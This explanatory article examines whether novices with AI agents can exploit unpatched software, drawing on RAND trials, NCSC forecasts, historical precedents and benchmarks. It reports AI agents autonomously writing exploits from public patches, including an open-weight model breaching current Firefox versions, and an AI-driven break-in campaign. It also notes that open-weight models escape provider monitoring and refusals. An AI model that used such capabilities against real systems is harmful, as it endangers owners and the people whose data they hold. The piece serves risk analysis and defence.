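# Could a novice with AI access exploit unpatched software, and is it only a matter of time?

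## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues write that it is reasonable to assume unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now", in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a June 2026 report from the nonprofit research institute RAND. A system is unpatched when its owner has not installed the software maker's published fix for a flaw, and many owners are slow to do so. The claim is that a person with no hacking training can have an AI system break in during that delay, or will soon be able to. The researchers based it on tests in which AI agents solved hacking exercises that almost everyone using 2025 chatbots had failed.

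Unskilled attackers, known as "script kiddies", existed before AI could help them. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes such people as using tools that others wrote, with little understanding of computers or security. They had the ability to attack without the skill. Sperisen and colleagues point out that a script kiddie could not exploit even a publicly known flaw until a better programmer had prepared the code, whereas an AI agent can now write and run that code on request. The new part of the claim is therefore that a novice no longer needs a skilled programmer to prepare the code first.

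### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not allow, such as reading other people's records. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. A patch is a software update that removes the vulnerability.

In an invented example, a small company sells appointment software to dental clinics, and in 2023 one of its programmers forgets to add a permission check. Nobody notices until 2 March 2026, when a security researcher finds the mistake and reports it privately to the company. If a criminal had found it first and used it in February, it would have been a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no patch exists when someone first uses it.

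On 1 April the company's programmers add a fix to the program's source code, which anyone can read online. On 8 April the company releases the update with an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. From that day the flaw is a known vulnerability, meaning one that is public and usually has a patch. Specialists call this an "n-day" or "one-day" vulnerability.

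One clinic's computers install the update overnight. Another clinic waits until 29 April because its technician wants to test the new version first. A third never installs it, because the employee who set up the server left in 2024 and nobody else remembers the machine. On 13 April an attacker uses the flaw to copy patient records from the third clinic's server.

People often run together three intervals in this story:

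- The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible in public code and the update reaching users. Here it lasted a week, from 1 to 8 April.
- The patching delay is the time between an update being available and a given system installing it. It was one night at the first clinic and three weeks at the clinic with the cautious technician, and at the forgotten server it is still running.
- The time to exploit is the time between disclosure of a vulnerability and its first known use in an attack, in this case five days. It is negative if the attack came first.

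The advisory that prompts careful owners to update their software also describes the flaw to attackers. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes "bespoke" attacks, which specialists build for a purpose, often around a zero-day, from "commodity" attacks, which use simple tools that anyone can find online. According to the paper, a bespoke attack usually becomes a commodity once it is public, sometimes within days, and then threatens every computer without the patch. Script kiddies relied on these commodity attacks. If the RAND researchers are right, a novice with an agent could attack without waiting for such tools to appear.

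Known vulnerabilities are also the easier target. They do not demand the precision that unknown flaws do, according to *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, a news article in the computing society magazine Communications of the ACM. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, notes that nearly every member treats the discovery of unknown flaws, or zero-days, as a major threshold. The claim about novices and unpatched software requires much less, because someone else has already found the flaw and published a description of it.

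### Agents, and two ways of reaching a model

A chatbot returns text, so the user still has to run the commands, make sense of the error messages and come back with a better question. An agent is an AI model that runs tools and commands itself, reads the results and continues towards a goal. The difference probably matters more to a beginner than to an expert, because a beginner lacks the skill to run the commands and work out why they failed.

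People use models in two main ways. The first is through an API (application programming interface), a channel that lets one program use another. Customers pay to use a model on its provider's computers, and the provider can monitor requests, refuse them and cut off a customer. The second is to use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run outside its maker's control. A novice who can succeed only with the best model available through an API depends on the provider failing to notice, while no provider monitors a novice who runs an open-weight model.

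### The stage of an attack that the claim is about

An attacker chooses a target, gains entry, extends control and then profits. The NCSC divides an attack slightly differently, into survey, delivery (reaching a point where the attacker can use a vulnerability), breach (using it) and affect (doing what the attacker came to do). The RAND sentence is about gaining entry, which covers the NCSC's delivery and breach. It is not about whether a novice could then take over the rest of the clinic's network, find the backups, and collect a ransom without getting caught.

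A campaign in August and September 2026 looks very different depending on whether one counts break-ins or networks taken over. The security company GreyNoise watched an attacker direct hundreds of AI agents at servers running a print-management product whose maker had published an advisory days before. The attacker got into servers at 395 identified organisations and, by the time of GreyNoise's last observation, had gained administrator control of the wider network at 12. The attacker had not yet followed up on every break-in, so 12 in 395 is not a success rate.

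The two common tests of AI hacking ability also cover different stages of an attack. A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a hacking exercise with a planted flaw and a clear signal of success, and it often tests a single step such as entry. A cyber range is a simulated network on which researchers can test a multi-step attack. The ranges that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built start at the point of initial network access, so a good score on them is mostly evidence of an ability to extend control after entry. Both kinds of test tend to leave out defenders who notice the intruder and respond, as Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge about their own exercises.

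### Four claims that sound like one

People who say that novices with AI can hack unpatched systems may mean any of the following:

1. An AI model can exploit a known vulnerability.
2. A novice can get a model to do so.
3. Novices have done so against real victims.
4. Novices do so often enough to change the total harm from cyberattacks.

Each can be true while the next is false. Suppose engineers at a security company spend a month building software around a model, and the resulting system breaks into a test copy of the dental program. That shows the model can exploit the flaw, but a receptionist with a subscription to the same model may still fail, because the provider refuses the request or because the receptionist cannot tell a failed attack from a mistyped address. A model's ability and a beginner's result can differ, so they need separate measurements. *Investigating the potential use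 of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly all participants failed the harder attack chains with or without AI.

Suppose the receptionist succeeds on a practice server at home. It could still be true that no novice has ever done this to a real victim. Most people who could commit a crime do not, and those who want to may find it easier to use a stolen password. It is also hard to tell from a real incident whether the attacker was a novice, because investigators can see what an attacker did much more easily than what the attacker understood. The print-server campaign involved real victims, a known vulnerability and heavy use of AI, but GreyNoise's account does not establish that the person behind it was a novice. The company had been tracking attacks on other products from the same internet address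 since early July, which if anything suggests that the attacker had experience.

Suppose twenty novices with AI agents break into two hundred clinics in a month. If criminals with ready-made tools would have broken into the same clinics anyway, the total harm is the same. This is why researchers talk about uplift, the difference between what a person achieves with AI and what the same kind of person achieves without it. A claim about total harm needs that comparison for all attackers, which is far harder to make than for the participants in a trial.

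The inference also fails in the other direction. Total harm could rise with no novices involved, if one experienced criminal used AI agents to attack hundreds of organisations at once. In its list of open questions, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes uplift that accumulates across many novices from uplift that lets a single actor attack on a large scale. Either kind could explain a jump in break-ins after the release of a new model.

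### What "novice", "unpatched" and "eventually" leave open

A workable definition of a novice is someone who could not write or adapt an exploit unaided, but actual usage differs considerably. Sperisen and colleagues require only that a person be able to install a commercial coding agent. In the company safety thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in January 2026, Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor" and Amazon to a moderately skilled one, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive work. Several companies add that the AI's help must be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum admits that developers must judge for themselves what those words mean.

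The looseness of the word "novice" affects how people read real cases. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), an account by the security staff of Amazon's cloud business, describes a criminal or small group whose skill the investigators rated low to medium. A TechCentral.ie headline called this attacker a "novice". The attacker could run standard hacking software, which most people cannot, but could not compile custom exploits or work out why an attempt had failed. That makes the attacker a novice under the definition above, but not if the word means someone with no hacking skill at all.

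"Unpatched" usually means that a patch exists but the owner has not installed it, as with the forgotten clinic server. It can also mean that no patch exists, because the maker has not written one yet or no longer supports the product. The RAND claim is most plausible in the first sense, where the flaw is already publicly documented. Even then, a missing patch does not always leave a system open to attack. The server may be unreachable from the internet, or another defence may protect it. GreyNoise saw a web firewall stop the attacker at one apparently vulnerable server. A count of unpatched machines therefore overstates the number that anyone could enter.

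Unpatched software is also different from badly run software, although news coverage often confuses the two. The NCSC uses "vulnerability" broadly to cover flaws, legitimate features that attackers misuse, and user error such as a guessable or unchanged default password. Of these, only flaws can require an exploit that a patch would defeat. An attacker who guesses a password, for example, can log in without an exploit.

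Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker described by AWS compromised more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries, and the investigators saw no exploitation of flaws in those devices. The attacker got in through management pages that the owners had left open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords. Attempts to exploit known vulnerabilities on other systems mostly failed, partly because the owners had installed the patches. The campaign is good evidence that AI lets a low-skilled attacker work at scale. It is slight evidence against the claim that such an attacker can exploit unpatched software, but it ended before April 2026, the date of the AI capabilities on which the RAND researchers based their claim.

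"Eventually" is the vaguest of the three words. It could mean that some novice will someday exploit some unpatched system, which ready-made tools had already made true before modern AI existed. It could also mean that any novice will be able to enter most unpatched systems on demand, which is a far stronger claim. The RAND wording, "many", falls somewhere between the two and does not specify a number.

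The date also depends on which model the novice can get. In AISI's cyber tests, V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. AISI warned that the V4-Pro result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the larger jumps that came after Opus 4.5. The targets will also have changed by the time anyone can download a model able to exploit the flaws of 2026, because many owners will have patched those flaws and programmers will have introduced others.

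The prediction that something is "only a matter of time" gives no date, so it cannot turn out wrong. A testable version might be that by the end of 2027, a person with no security training, using a model that anyone can download, will be able to break into at least half of the internet-facing servers that are missing a patch released more than a month earlier.

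## Why do people say it is only a matter of time?

The argument that novices with AI will sooner or later break into unpatched systems has four premises:

1. AI models can do the technical work of exploiting a known vulnerability.
2. That ability spreads to more people and gets cheaper.
3. Many systems stay unpatched.
4. Some people will try.

If all four hold for long enough, some novice with a capable model will come across a machine that the model can break into.

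The third premise is the least controversial. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws for which owners had been slow to install existing patches. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", such as running systems past the end of their supported life. For a while, AI may even add to the backlog of patches that owners must install to protect their machines. Horne said that the programmers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

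### Who makes the argument

Schneier makes the fullest case for the second and fourth premises in his July 2026 essay on the gap between skill and ability. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but notes that all hacking then required skill. He argues that most AI systems can now carry out attacks with little prompting, although they still do better when skilled people use them.

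Schneier expects safeguards to delay the spread of this ability but not stop it. Companies can make their own models refuse harmful requests, but people will pass around open-weight models much as script kiddies passed around tools. For the same reason, having models report suspicious users to the authorities "could buy us a few months at best". Schneier also doesn't think developers can remove the dangerous knowledge, because a model needs it to find and fix flaws for defenders.

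On the fourth premise, Schneier compares hackers with doctors and engineers. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, yet murderous doctors are rare, which Schneier attributes to the moral code they learn during their long training. A person who gets the ability from a machine skips that training. One reader replied under the essay that medical schools also screen people out, since teachers fail students who seem dangerous. A novice with an agent avoids the screening too, so the worry remains even if screening is part of the explanation. Another reader made a stronger objection, that anyone who wants to kill can already find a way, so murder is rare mostly because few people want to commit it. If hacking is similar, there will be far fewer new attackers than people with access to a capable model. The premise still holds, since it requires only that some people try, but we can't tell from it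 how many will.

The much-quoted line "The timeline is not years, it is months" comes from the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), a June warning on the US National Security Agency's website. The heads of six agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States signed it. The line refers to the time until advanced AI models transform both attack and defence. The statement does not mention novices. Its closest remark is that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors", with no estimate of how far or for whom. The agencies also told organisations to patch faster, take unnecessary systems off the internet and deal with software that its makers no longer support. They admitted that none of this advice was new, but they would be unlikely to give it if they thought the third premise was beyond anyone's control.

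### The official forecasts, checked

The NCSC has made more specific predictions, using a British government scale in which "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "unlikely" means 25–35%.

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, said AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It also estimated how much AI would help different attackers at each stage of an attack. Novices, including opportunistic criminals and hacktivists, would gain most in tricking people, for example with fake emails. In malware and exploits, they would get only "moderate uplift", the second-lowest of four levels, from a low base. They would get no uplift in lateral movement, which means spreading from the first machine to others on the network.

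In the same document, the NCSC also said that writing exploits would continue to depend on human expertise, and that any limited gain was highly likely to go to attackers who were already capable. This is hard to reconcile with a moderate uplift for novices, unless they get it second-hand. The NCSC did think that capable criminal groups would almost certainly sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. But someone who buys a finished tool is still a script kiddie, so the 2024 forecast did not predict novices whose agents write exploits on request.

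Serious cyber incidents in the UK then increased, which fits the direction of the forecast, but it is hard to say how much AI contributed. CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week* gives the NCSC's count of "nationally significant" incidents as 204 in a year, up from 89 the year before. Many of them involved hostile states or capable criminals, and the count does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the rate had held fairly steady since the previous October, with most incidents now traced to foreign governments. A wave of attacks by novices would probably not produce this pattern, although novices might mostly hit small victims that never reach a national count.

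The caution about novices and exploits was justified for most of the two years. Sperisen and colleagues report that people in RAND's earlier trial got no statistically significant uplift from the chatbots of August 2025. The researchers changed their minds because of agents from April 2026, three months after the forecast period ended.

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, said that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, increasing attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by then, so it expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep up and a large proportion that do not. Here too, it expected novices to gain, from a low base, by buying services from skilled criminals.

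By November 2026, only part of this had come true. Martin reports that software makers were finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Horne still warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. The forecast has not failed, since "by 2027" may include that year, but people who treat the rise as established are claiming more than the evidence supports.

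The 2025 assessment also called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. Early evidence supported this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. Models have improved since, and in December 2026 the agency published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Even "unlikely" on the government's scale means roughly a one in three chance, and a novice could break into one unpatched server without an end-to-end advanced attack.

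The agency's newer forecasts run to 2028. One, reported by Computer Weekly, is that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure. Like the earlier ones, it gives no figure for scale, so people could dispute whether it came true.

### What "eventually" amounts to in numbers

A simple calculation explains why the argument feels so strong. Suppose that *n* novices each make one attempt at breaking into an unpatched system, that every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

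1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success (*p*) and people make 1,000 attempts (*n*), the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. It passes 50% at 139 attempts. So even if nearly every attempt fails, one is almost certain to succeed somewhere once enough people try, and AI raises *n* by making attempts easier.

The same numbers mean that about 995 of the 1,000 novices fail. "Some novice will do it once" is therefore a weak claim, since it can be true even when almost every novice fails. The stronger claim, that most novices can do it reliably, requires *p* to be well above 50% or each person to make enough retries. At 0.5% per attempt, a novice would need 460 independent attempts for a 90% chance of success. An agent might make that many, but the owner of any single target would have many chances to notice. Evidence that some novice has succeeded, such as one confirmed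 case, is therefore little evidence that most novices can do it reliably.

Treating the attempts as independent also overstates the chance that at least one succeeds. Many novices will use the same few models against the same few products, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. An anonymous reader of Schneier's essay made a similar point, that a defence either stops every script kiddie or lets them all through. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model's provider blocks this kind of request completely, and that otherwise each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The average is still 0.5% per attempt, and the expected number of successes among 1,000 novices is still five. But the chance of at least one success drops from 99.3% to about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that every attempt is blocked.

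One attempt can also make the next one easier. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model build on progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. A half-repaired system may therefore be easier for the second attacker than it was for the first.

The calculation changes most if defenders learn. Suppose that *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, starts at 0.5% and that defenders cut it by 1% of its current value after each attempt, to 0.495%, then 0.490%, and so on. The expected number of successes over unlimited attempts is the sum of this series, 0.005 ÷ 0.01 = 0.5. Because each probability is small, the chance of no success is close to e^(−0.5), or 61%. The chance that anyone ever succeeds is therefore about 39%, however long people keep trying.

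In general, eventual success is certain only if the probabilities of success on each attempt add up to infinity. Even then, it may take an enormous number of attempts. If *p* fell to a half of its starting value on the second attempt, a third on the third, a quarter on the fourth and so on, eventual success would be certain, but it would take about 10^60 attempts to reach a 50% chance of success.

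Defenders across the whole internet are almost certainly not improving at anything like 1% per attempt. At that rate, *p* would fall below one in four million after 1,000 attempts, which attackers can make in a day. Better models also push *p* up, and programmers keep writing new flaws. A single well-run organisation can do better, because it can fix the weakness that an attack exposes and change its network in ways an attacker cannot. According to Martin's report, this is why the NCSC thinks the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", though it warns that they have to invest to realise it. So it is reasonable to say "only a matter of time" about the internet's forgotten servers taken together, but the phrase does not reliably predict what will happen to any particular organisation.

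### Metasploit, Shodan and the collapse that did not come

Security experts have heard warnings like this before. In October 2003 HD Moore, who tested companies' defences for a living, released Metasploit, a free program that collects exploits and lets people run them from a menu. The first version came with 11 exploits. Moore (2010) recalls in *Metasploit and Money* that public exploit code was often useless to professionals at the time, because the people who wrote it had built in fixed details and left out the information others needed to change them.

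By the following July there were 35, and Hachman (2004), in *Open-Source Exploit Tool*, summed up a conference demonstration as "point, click, root", where "root" means full control of a machine. A researcher at the conference worried that script kiddies would use the program to take over computers quickly. TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*, written when the project was almost ten years old, reports that the installer was downloaded about 65,000 times in a typical month. It also quotes "HD Moore's Law", coined by the security researcher Joshua Corman, which states that "casual attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit."

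Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, followed in 2009. It lists the software many of them appear to be running, so someone with an exploit could look up possible targets. Together, the two tools seemed to give an unskilled person both exploits and targets. Some attackers certainly used them, and break-ins continued, but the internet did not collapse and most organisations kept operating.

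The tools may still have done harm, since nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them. Pete Lindstrom, an analyst whom TechTarget interviewed, thought an organisation could reduce its own risk by testing itself with Metasploit even as overall risk rose, because attackers could strike before most owners had time to patch. Marcus Ranum, the security chief at Tenable, had once believed that Metasploit "absolutely increases risk". He later saw a "co-evolutionary process", in which easier attacks push owners to strengthen their systems, and doubted that anyone knew enough to work out the net effect.

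The outcome was mild partly because Metasploit added less to attackers' abilities than its critics feared. Defending the program in eWeek, its developers said that most of its exploits came from code that was already public. They also said that in a handful of cases they had released the first public exploit, then found that underground groups had already had one for some time.

The other part is that the tools made some steps of an attack cheap and left others as they were.

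| Step | What the tools changed | What still took skill |
|---|---|---|
| Finding machines that may have the flaw | Shodan turned much of this into a search | Telling real targets from machines that only looked vulnerable |
| Writing the exploit | Very little: an expert still had to write each one | Nearly all of it |
| Running the exploit | Metasploit turned this into a choice from a menu | Choosing the right exploit and settings |
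| Dealing with a failed attempt | Little | Working out why it failed and changing the code |
| Going further after entry | Metasploit automated some tasks | Finding anything valuable without getting caught |

Writing the exploit was the bottleneck. The best figures on how long it took come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group of professional researchers. For 159 of them, RAND knew both when the group had found the flaw and when it had a fully working exploit. The median gap was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less and 71% took 31 days or less, but one in ten took over 90 days and the slowest took 955.

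These numbers are for zero-days, but they exclude the time spent finding the flaw, which a public advisory also saves an attacker. That makes them a fair rough guide to the work that remains once a vulnerability is known. They could be too low, because the people in RAND's data usually understood the flaw from having found it themselves, while someone who starts from an advisory may have to reconstruct it. They could also be too high, because they count calendar days, including any weeks when nobody was working on the exploit, and because the group's customers sometimes wanted an exploit to work on several versions of a product. Either way, the 22-day median was for specialists who could reuse parts of their earlier work, and a novice would realistically never have produced a working exploit.

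This explains why Metasploit's menu of exploits grew only as fast as skilled people could add to it. Outside volunteers offered exploits, but Moore admits that the core developers had to rewrite large portions of many of them, and completely rewrote the first two or three from most newcomers. Once owners had patched the flaws that the menu covered, a novice had to wait for an expert to add another exploit.

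An agent that can write and repair exploits removes this wait, so the precedent is weakest at the most important step. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) makes a similar argument about governments. Cyber operations have rarely had the broad, lasting effects that theorists expected, and Sulmeyer thinks the main reason was a shortage of experts. AI that supplies the expertise would relieve that shortage. If this is right, the failure of earlier predictions is poor evidence that the present one will fail too.

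Ranum's point about pressure on owners applies better to AI agents. Defenders can run agents against their own systems, as companies did with Metasploit, and the British government already has. Its Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot and went on to find hundreds of potential security issues in live government systems, according to Martin. Owners still have to install the patches, though, and the owner of a forgotten server is unlikely to test it at all. The Shodan precedent applies almost unchanged. Looking up targets was already easy by 2010, so agents have less to add there, and novices still lacked an exploit that worked on the targets they found.

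### WannaCry and the patch that was already there

People who say it is only a matter of time can point to the WannaCry attack of 2017 as a precedent. On 14 March that year, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for the flaw that had leaked from the NSA. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch was released, attackers used the exploit to spread WannaCry, a worm, which is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next with nobody operating it. WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom on hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments.

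The following month another destructive attack, NotPetya, spread partly by the same exploit. By then the patch was more than three months old, and WannaCry had been front-page news for weeks. Something similar had happened in 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm hit 75,000 systems even though a patch existed, according to TechTarget. Slammer drew largely on demonstration code that the researcher David Litchfield had presented at a security conference, and Litchfield said the episode "shook my academic bubble".

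WannaCry is strong evidence for the third premise. It also shows a gap in the reassuring argument about Metasploit, because a shortage of experts limits how many exploits exist, but not how much damage one can do after it leaks. Experts had to build the exploit WannaCry used only once, and each further victim took the attackers almost no extra work.

WannaCry is much weaker as a precedent for novices. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack, and one of the best-resourced intelligence agencies in the world developed the exploit. The case shows what happens when someone uses a finished exploit against unpatched machines, but not whether a person without skill can produce one. The flaw was also unusually suited to a worm, since the exploit worked over a network without anyone clicking on anything. Many vulnerabilities can't be exploited that way, and an AI agent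 can't change that.

Agents could still do similar damage more slowly. WannaCry depended on one flaw, which a single patch fixed. An attacker whose agents can write exploits could work through a year's advisories and try a different flaw on each machine, so an owner who had installed the most famous patch but skipped the others would still be exposed. Each attempt would take computing time and might attract attention, drawbacks that WannaCry's creators did not face with each new victim.

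## Can AI models turn a published flaw into a working exploit?

AI models can now turn many published flaws into working exploits, including some in well-defended software such as web browsers. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as an agent on 15 known vulnerabilities. GPT-4 had the public description of each flaw and tools for attacking test copies of the software. It exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts. The nine other models in the study, eight of them open-weight, exploited none.

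Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw, a success rate of 7%. It had identified the right flaw in five cases, so it also had trouble exploiting flaws it had found. Someone attacking unpatched software does have the description, so the 87% success rate is more relevant. But that figure counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked, and a single attempt worked 40% of the time.

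Each attempt cost $3.52 on average, and each success cost about $8.80. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost about $25 per flaw, assuming half an hour's work. That assumption suggests the flaws were fairly easy to exploit, and several of the 15 were in WordPress plug-ins and little-known web applications. By comparison, the professionals in RAND's study of zero-day exploits took a median of 22 days to develop an exploit.

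Fifteen flaws is also a small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from all known vulnerabilities, the true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 62% to 96%. But the researchers left out closed-source software, whose code the public cannot read, and any flaw they could not reproduce, for example because the public description was too vague. GPT-4 would probably have done worse on the flaws they left out.

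Another objection is that working exploits for some of the flaws may already have been public. GPT-4 could search the web, so it might have found and adapted somebody else's code. Most of its exploits cannot have come from its training data, since it exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after that data ended, but it could still have found them by searching. Fang and colleagues point out that many disclosures come without step-by-step instructions, though someone could have posted an exploit elsewhere. The objection makes little difference to the owner of an unpatched server. It does more to weaken the idea that an agent replaces a skilled programmer, because script kiddies could already look up published code and run it.

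### Crashing a program and taking control of it

*CyberGym* (2025) is a much larger test, with 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The AI agent receives a description of a flaw and the program's source code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. In June 2025, the best combinations of model and agent software succeeded about 20% of the time. Models had improved in the year since GPT-4 scored 87%, so the lower score almost certainly reflects harder tasks.

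Success in CyberGym usually means making the program crash. For some flaws, triggering the flaw is the whole attack. With the missing permission check in the dental software, for instance, anyone who reached the right page could read the records. But triggering a flaw in how a program handles memory often just crashes the program. That might take the clinic's system offline for a while. To copy the records, the attacker would have to make the program follow new instructions, which is usually much harder.

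*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models get from a crash towards full control. It used 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs the code of web pages in Chrome and several other browsers, with V8's normal protections switched on. The agent received the patch and a description of the flaw, and could take up to 300 turns. The score had 16 checkpoints, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws in the version of V8 then in use, so the top of the scale corresponds to work that specialists get paid for.

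In May 2026, Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models, which reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw and often caused a crash. Only one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, took control of the program, and it did so on a single flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on general release, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws, or 44%. Counting only crashes would have made the public models look much closer to Mythos Preview than they were.

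This is a reason to check what a model's cyber score measures. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, June 2026), a successor to CyberGym with 920 flaws, adds the tasks of finding and repairing a flaw, but it too tests nothing closer to an exploit than reproducing the flaw. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a technical report on models trained for security work, takes its numerical comparisons from CyberGym and capture-the-flag exercises. It uses ExploitBench and a similar benchmark, ExploitGym, only to look for the limits of what the models can do.

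The newest scores for complete exploits come from ExploitGym, which Lee and Brumley describe as 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for approved security customers, scored 48.5% in November 2026, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. ExploitGym marks each attempt only as a pass or a fail, so the score does not show whether the failed attempts came close.

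AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, based on V4-Pro and on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026. It judged the model to be about as capable at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February.

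Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was more capable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company held back the model's files for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months before. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had argued that such abilities would spread, so it was useful that someone else confirmed their finding in October.

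### Six Firefox releases at $1,000 each

When programmers fix a flaw, the change to the code shows where the flaw was. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* tested whether models could use such changes to build exploits. Without help, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. From 21 Windows kernel patches, it built eight that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The Windows result is important because many organisations depend on software whose source code, like that of Windows, is not public. Fang's group had tested only open-source programs.

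Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, then tried something similar with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry and four colleagues, 2026) describes how the group had the model try to exploit Firefox during the patch gap, when fixes had been published but had not yet reached users. The goal was a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker who could do that could also steal saved passwords and log in to some of the victim's accounts.

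The model received a copy of the Firefox version, a few simple tools and everything public up to that version's release day, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of Epoch's full report. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the released version, and it then worked without help. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, describes such fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which changes concerned security.

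GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

This is harder in one respect than attacking a forgotten server, because the model had no advisory describing the flaw or identifying the change that fixed it. The targets were also fully up to date, so users could not have protected themselves by patching. But the attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

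The six successes are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because they covered three main versions of Firefox and one follow-up release of each, which share most of their code. Every attack on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished vulnerability to get past Firefox's remaining protections. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. If they are right, the success rate might well be lower on later versions.

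The second flaw also makes it harder to say what the experiment tested. The claim about novices depends only on whether a model can exploit a published fix, but the experiment also involved using an unpublished flaw. Many attacks on unpatched software would not need that extra step, so the Firefox result probably understates what GLM-5.3 can do in those cases.

### Why the same approach failed on Chrome

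Epoch made similar attempts against Google's Chrome, which failed after it spent around $100,000 on computing. This doesn't show that Chrome is a hundred times as hard to exploit as Firefox, because the $1,000 per Firefox version covers only one attack once everything was ready. Epoch's total spending on Firefox, including preliminary tests and work on a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment, was also over $100,000, roughly what it spent on Chrome.

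The failure could be due to better protections in Chrome, the lack of a second flaw like the one that helped the model with Firefox, or the researchers finding better instructions for one browser than for the other. Ament and colleagues do not consider the result strong evidence that Chrome is safe from such attacks. They say Kimi K3.1 Pro, another model whose files were due for release in early November, may be stronger at this kind of work.

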